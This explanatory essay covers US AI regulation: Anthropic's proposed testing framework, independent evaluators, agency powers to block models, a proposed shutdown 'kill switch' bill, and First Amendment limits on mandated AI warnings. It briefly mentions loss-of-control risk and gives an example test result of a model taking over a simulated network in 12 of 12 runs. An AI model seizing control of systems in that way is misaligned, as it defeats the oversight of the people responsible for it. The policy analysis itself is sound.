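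Under an executive order signed by President Trump, US government access to models before release is voluntary, according to Quartz. Anthropic's framework would go much further by requiring some developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development.

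Within six months after the law is enacted, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk reports and its most capable models, and would publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

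Anthropic sets out several options for blocking a dangerous model. A government agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time and access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

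One optional protection against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. In drug regulation, by contrast, FDA staff analyse the trial data and make their own judgement. The restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons, but if an evaluator overlooked a danger, the agency might know about it and be unable to act on that knowledge.

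Congress has considered similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft under negotiation in September. The draft would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Senators had not yet published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

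To deal with emergencies after release, a bipartisan House bill would require a way to shut models down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That could stop a model running on the developer's own computers but would do little about copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

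Unlike a boxed warning, a power to block a model doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, so it protects even people who never deal with the developer. But wrongly blocking a model does more harm than exaggerating a warning, which customers can disregard. The block stops even hospitals and software companies from using the model to find their own security flaws.

### Whether the US government can require a warning

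A federal or state law requiring developers to publish a boxed warning would regulate their speech, so they could challenge it under the First Amendment. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that the result can depend on how strict a test the court applies. Under the lenient test, from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, the government can generally require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

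A 2024 Colorado law required large social media platforms to give users under 18 research-based information about the effects of social media on their brains and health. A platform could comply by showing a pop-up once a user had spent an hour on it in a day, or whenever they used it between 10 pm and 6 am, and repeating it at least every 30 minutes. A teenager who used the platform for four hours in the afternoon would see the message about seven times, which seems likely to cause the same habituation as ordinary software warnings.

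In *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law before it took effect. Judge William Martínez accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest, but he found that the platforms were probably engaged in expressive speech and applied strict scrutiny. He concluded that Colorado could probably have used a less restrictive measure. He also held that letting platforms choose their own wording made no difference, because the law still forced them to speak.

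Colorado argued on appeal that its warning label law required only factual, research-based information from companies about their own products (MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026)). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026)). The appeals court will not settle the dispute in this case because Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had filed a brief against the law.

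Other states face the same challenge from NetChoice, the trade association that sued Colorado. Minnesota's law on warning pop-ups was on hold at the start of July (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). NetChoice argues that the law forces websites to deliver the state's message on a question that researchers still dispute (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). The state replies that the law poses little risk of discouraging speech (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

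California's warning law was challenged in October (Bilyk, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*, 2026). NetChoice sued New York on 13 November, objecting to warnings written by the state (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

AI disclosure has done better in court so far. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it. The judge refused to block the law for now. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court reasoned that the information helps people choose between models, so the law probably regulates only commercial speech.

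California made the same argument on appeal, calling the disclosure "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that transparency laws can reduce that control. But the state's win is provisional. Lawfare notes that the judge examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules and warned that xAI could still win as the case develops.

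A boxed warning for business customers would resemble the California disclosure more than a pop-up for teenagers, because it would describe a product to people deciding whether to buy it. The warning would be easier to defend where it reports facts, such as a model taking over a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs, provided the test conditions appear beside the result. Advice to consider a less capable model would be harder to defend, because it is closer to the kind of message that Colorado could not impose.

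A required AI warning would be vulnerable to a legal challenge if the evidence for it were disputed. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether it causes cancer. A developer could make a similar argument against a warning that its model might help someone build a weapon, especially if the tests behind it were inconclusive.

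Even an accurate boxed warning could be blocked because of its size. In 2019 the same court blocked a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20% of some advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that a smaller warning would be less effective. A law on AI warnings would therefore need evidence for its format as well as its contents. A legislature that copied the FDA's box might have to run the kind of test that the FDA considered unnecessary for its own label format.

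The First Amendment limits only what the government can compel, so developers can still adopt a boxed warning voluntarily, and a large customer can ask for one before signing a contract.
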